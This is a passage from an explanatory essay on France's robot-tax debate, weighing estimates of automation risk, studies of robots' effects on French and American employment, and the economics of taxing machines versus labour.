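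## Was automation reducing employment, and would a robot tax slow investment?

Hamon's critics thought both proposals rested on a false premise. Fondation Concorde called the end of work a myth and pointed out that the motor car put coachmen out of business but created work for taxi drivers, mechanics and dealers. It cited an OECD estimate that digital technology would destroy 9% of jobs. Other forecasts at the time went above 40%. Much of the gap came from how forecasters classified jobs.

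### Jobs at risk and jobs lost

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within about twenty years. The consultancy Roland Berger applied their method to France and arrived at 42%. In January 2017 France's employment advisory council, the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi, examined both figures in *Automatisation, numérisation et emploi*. It noted that Frey and Osborne had judged whole occupations, counting every job in an occupation as high-risk once its probability of automation reached 70%. Fifteen large occupations on their high-risk list, including shop assistants, cashiers and office clerks, made up 23% of all American jobs. If all the jobs in the 47% disappeared, the country would therefore have no cashiers. Frey told the council that he had meant to identify possible risks, and that the outcome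 was not inevitable.

The OECD figure came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), who looked at the tasks individual workers reported doing. People with the same job title often do different things, and most of them do something hard to automate. On this basis, they estimated that only 9% of jobs in France were at high risk. Nicolas Le Ru of France Stratégie, a government research body, got 15% from employees' answers about how strictly they followed instructions and whether customers set their pace. The council's own estimate was about 10%, according to Institut Sapiens' *Formation professionnelle* (2019).

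All these percentages describe existing jobs that machines might be able to take over. They leave out the jobs that new technology creates, and they don't predict how many employers will buy the machines. Zierahn told the council that economic, legal and social obstacles slow adoption, and that workers can switch to other tasks within the same job. Fondation Concorde was therefore wrong to describe the 9% as jobs that would be destroyed, although the mistake made its case look weaker than it was.

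Even 9% of France's labour force of about 28 million would mean more than two million jobs. The OECD's estimate for France had also risen to 16% by 2019, according to *Les enjeux d'une taxe sur les robots* (2019), a working paper by the secretariat of the Conseil d'orientation des retraites, the French pensions council.

### The hot-dog economy

Philippe Waechter, an economist in asset management, discussed Hamon's premise in a newspaper column. In *Innovation and Employment*, he borrowed an example from Paul Krugman's *The Accidental Theorist* (1997), in which an economy makes only hot dogs and buns, and consumers always want one of each.

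The economy has 120 million workers, half making hot dogs and half making buns. A hot dog and a bun each take one worker two days to make, so the country produces 30 million of each a day. Then a new method halves the time needed to make a hot dog. If people kept buying 30 million hot dogs a day, the industry would need only 30 million workers, and the other 30 million would lose their jobs.

In Krugman's example, workers who lose their jobs making hot dogs find new ones making buns. With 40 million people making hot dogs and 80 million making buns, the economy produces 40 million hot dogs with buns a day. Hot-dog output has risen by a third and hot-dog employment has fallen by a third, but everybody still has a job. Waechter suggested replacing hot dogs with "manufacturing" and buns with "services", which gives a fair picture of what happened in rich countries over several decades.

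The example shows that total employment can hold up when one industry loses jobs, but only if displaced workers move to the other industry and consumers buy what they make there. A 55-year-old welder may not find work in a care home, or may find it only at much lower pay. Waechter accepted that the adjustment could be difficult in the short term, and he thought machines that learn without explicit instructions might change the historical pattern. Labour is also the only input in Krugman's economy, so nobody owns the machines, and the example leaves out Hamon's complaint that shareholders would collect most of the gains.

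### Do countries with more robots have less unemployment?

Fondation Concorde offered a table as proof that robots and unemployment were unrelated:

| Country | World rank | Robots per 10,000 employees | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 | 531 | 3.4% |
| Singapore | 2 | 398 | 2.2% |
| Japan | 3 | 305 | 3.1% |
| Germany | 4 | 301 | 3.9% |
| United States | 5 | 176 | 4.8% |
| France | 14 | 127 | 9.6% |

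Unemployment tends to be lower where there are more robots, with a correlation of about −0.7 between the two columns of the table. This doesn't establish that France would create jobs by buying more robots.

Six countries are too few to show how robots affect unemployment, especially when the table skips from fifth place to fourteenth. The robot figures also cover manufacturing employees, while the unemployment rates cover the whole labour force. Above all, countries differ in other ways, including training, labour law and export industries. An ageing population could produce the same pattern by itself, since a shortage of young workers encourages firms to automate and makes it easier for the remaining workers to find jobs. The table does rule out the claim that a country with many robots must have mass unemployment. To isolate the effect of robots, economists need to compare places or firms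 that are otherwise similar.

### What happened where robots arrived

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some of which had more of the industries where robots were spreading, such as car manufacturing. To separate the effect of better robots from other American trends, they used the pace at which the same industries had automated in Europe. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%. The loss was about six jobs in the area that received the robot, but the rest of the country gained from cheaper goods and higher profits.

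Their earlier results, already public in 2017, contradict the view that automation was harmless, but they don't support Hamon's forecast either. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers over this period, so the estimated national effect was 0.2 percentage points.

A similar method gave a larger effect in France. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel (2019), in *Intelligence artificielle, croissance et emploi*, compared 297 employment zones and estimated that each additional robot eliminated 10.7 jobs. Multiplied by the 20,000 robots France added between 1994 and 2014, this comes to 214,000 jobs, or less than 1% of the labour force. The effect was largest for the least educated workers and not significant for people with a secondary-school diploma or a degree.

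The total of 214,000 is probably too high. It adds up local job losses without subtracting gains elsewhere, an adjustment that nearly halved the American estimate. Carmakers also owned many of the robots and were moving plants for other reasons, so the total may include losses from factory closures that robots did not cause. However, leaving out the two most exposed zones did not weaken the result.

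Findings from other countries vary. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites a German study in which new jobs in business services made up for those lost in manufacturing. In Japan, cheaper robots increased employment in the industries that bought them, according to research summarised in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

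### How a firm can automate and hire

Studies of individual firms seem at first to contradict the local estimates, because firms that buy robots usually end up with more staff.

Suppose two furniture makers each employ 100 people and each sell 100 tables a week. One installs robots and now needs only 70 people to make 100 tables. It cuts its prices and sells 160 tables, which takes 112 people. If customers still want 200 tables in total, the other firm sells 40 and needs only 40 people. Employment in the industry has fallen by 48, even though the firm with robots has hired 12 more workers.

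Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found this pattern in French manufacturing. Of the 55,390 firms they studied, 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These were mostly large firms and accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. Hours worked rose by 10.9% more at these firms than at comparable ones, but employment fell at firms whose competitors had bought robots. Overall, a typical amount of robot adoption was associated with a 3.2% fall in industry employment, combining a 0.7% gain at the adopters with a 3.9% loss among competitors. The calculation excludes any jobs created in other industries when goods become cheaper.

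If the second furniture maker is in Poland, however, the robots have added 12 jobs in France. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, found evidence of this between 1995 and 2017. Firms that invested in modern machinery hired more people, including unskilled industrial workers, while their competitors lost jobs. Total employment also rose in industries facing strong import competition, but they found no significant effect in more sheltered industries.

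In *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) also found that French areas with more of this investment gained jobs and higher wages. Three of the same economists had found the opposite in 2019. The results may differ because the 2019 study counted industrial robots, while the later ones covered a much wider range of equipment, such as conveyors and computer-controlled machine tools. Robots may well destroy more jobs than other machines, in which case a tax on all automation would also hit equipment that helps French factories hire.

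Hamon's forecast therefore looks wrong for the machines that French industry had bought by 2017. Piketty expected automation to change working life less than others did, and this evidence fits his view better than Cohen's. But average employment figures obscure real losses among less educated workers and at competing firms.

These studies mostly concern factory equipment, but the newer worry is about software. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, although total employment had not visibly fallen. *No Widespread Displacement…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% lower than that of their peers. Statistics Canada, however, found that youth hiring had also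 dropped in jobs with little exposure, so AI may not be the only cause. So far, young people seem to be having more trouble finding a first job, rather than there being a general shortage of work. The people most affected are still the young adults Hamon wanted to pay first, which is awkward for his critics.

### Why a tax can stop a useful machine

Suppose a machine costs a firm €100,000 a year, including interest and wear, and saves €110,000 a year in other costs. The firm buys it. If the government adds a tax of €15,000 a year, the machine costs more than it saves and the firm keeps its old method. The government collects nothing, and the economy loses a €10,000 annual gain. The tax does harm by preventing investments like this one, whose gain is smaller than the tax. A machine that saved €150,000 would still be worth buying, and the tax would only take part of the profit.

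Fondation Concorde warned that the robot tax would raise the cost of capital and drive away private investment. It added that France already had one of the highest overall tax burdens in the world, at 44.5% of national income, and a 33% tax on company profits. It also claimed that the robot tax would make labour costs explode, but this doesn't follow, since a tax on machines doesn't directly make workers more expensive.

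Existing taxes can also distort the choice in the other direction. Suppose the same €100,000 machine would replace workers who cost the firm €80,000 in wages and €25,000 in social contributions. The firm saves €5,000 by automating, although the workers would be cheaper if neither were taxed. A tax on machines, or lower contributions on wages, could prevent this kind of automation. The argument is weaker where contributions fund pensions or insurance that workers value as part of their pay.

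The secretariat of the Conseil d'orientation des retraites was more concerned about who would end up paying. If investors can earn 5% after tax abroad but only 4% in France, they will eventually build their factories elsewhere. French workers then have less equipment, and their wages are lower as a result. The firm pays the tax, but its employees bear part of the cost, and they bear more of it when they have less bargaining power. For workers already on the SMIC, whose hourly pay can't legally fall, the tax might instead mean fewer jobs.

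How serious this is depends on how mobile robots are, which the secretariat left open. A company can't easily move an installed production line, but it can easily choose another country for the next one. The secretariat also argued that firms with robots already pay taxes. If automation makes them grow, they pay more tax on profits, and workers or customers may gain through higher wages or lower prices. In its view, proposals for a robot tax usually ignored these effects and treated the country as a closed economy. This is a good reply to the claim that each replaced worker's contributions disappear, but it doesn't guarantee that the new tax revenue will reach the social insurance funds that lost those contributions.

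### The design Hamon left open

Waechter observed that different versions of a robot tax could have opposite effects. Hamon's original idea, to levy social contributions on all value added, is an example.

Take two firms that each add 100 in value. One pays 70 in wages and the other pays 30. The government can raise the same total from either of two charges:

| | Wages | 30% charge on wages | 15% charge on value added |
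|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-intensive firm | 70 | 21 | 15 |
| Capital-intensive firm | 30 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 30 |

The switch moves 6 of the burden from the first firm to the second, whether or not the second owns any robots.

Replacing the existing 30% charge on wages with the charge on value added makes investment more expensive but hiring cheaper. If the government kept the wage charge and added the new one, the firms would pay 36 and 24, and both hiring and investment would become more expensive. Concorde's objection is much stronger against adding the charge than against using it as a replacement.

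The effect on investment also depends on how the tax treats new equipment. Firms can reclaim the VAT they pay on a machine, so VAT puts little extra burden on investment. A charge on value added could similarly let firms deduct the machine's full price, which would remove most of the penalty on buying it. But the charge would raise less money, at least in years of heavy investment.

Hamon's spring version, a contribution on robots, had a different weakness because it exempted firms whose workforce was growing. Institut Montaigne counted no revenue from it, partly because the exemption would excuse a large share of the firms the tax was aimed at. The findings of Acemoglu and colleagues strengthen this objection. Firms that bought robots tended to expand while jobs disappeared at competitors that had bought none, so many robot buyers would probably have paid nothing. A struggling firm that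 automated late in order to survive could have owed the full tax.

The institute pointed out that Hamon gave no method of calculation and had already promised to spend the proceeds of the tax, so they wouldn't reduce the deficit. But that promise doesn't show that the tax would raise no money.

### The case for a small robot tax

Some economists support taxing robots even if work doesn't become scarce. Economists usually advise governments to let firms choose the most efficient machines and then redistribute income through ordinary taxes. This works less well if taxes can depend on how much people earn but not on whether a machine has reduced the value of their skills. In that case, a robot tax helps the affected workers indirectly, by slowing the fall in their wages.

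Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles modelled the American economy in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017). In their model, older workers in routine jobs can't retrain, while young people can choose another occupation. The best policy in the model is to tax robots until the older workers have retired, then drop the tax. Keeping it after that would make production less efficient without protecting any workers who had been unable to choose another occupation.

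Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reached a similarly limited conclusion in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*. Using evidence on how robots had affected American wages at different income levels, they estimated that the best tax was between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, or €1,000 to €3,700 on a robot worth €100,000. They also showed that the best rate might fall as automation spread, even if inequality was rising. Since both papers are about the United States, they don't show how much investment a smaller country would lose by acting alone.

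A tax of this size could not have paid for much of the universal income. France had fewer than 40,000 industrial robots in 2014. Even if each was worth €200,000, a 3.7% tax would have raised just under €300 million, while the first-stage version of the universal income would have cost roughly €50 billion a year. Hamon could have raised far more by taxing all value added, but most of that revenue would have had little to do with robots.

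A narrower version of the idea returned to the French parliament in October 2025. *Amendement n° I-2753* (Lucas-Lundy, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the 2026 budget include a tax on automatic checkouts in food shops. The rate would be 1% of the "gross value" each machine produced, up to the amount of the SMIC. The revenue was meant to help pay for social support and training, and the sponsors called the tax a first step towards a general one on robots.

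The amendment applied to one kind of machine, so it did not have to define a robot, but it still required a way to measure what the machine produced. A checkout that handled €500,000 of groceries a year would owe €5,000 if "gross value" meant sales, and far less if it meant the shop's margin. The amendment did not define the term or specify whether the cap was an hourly, monthly or annual SMIC. Its sponsors withdrew it before the National Assembly could debate it.
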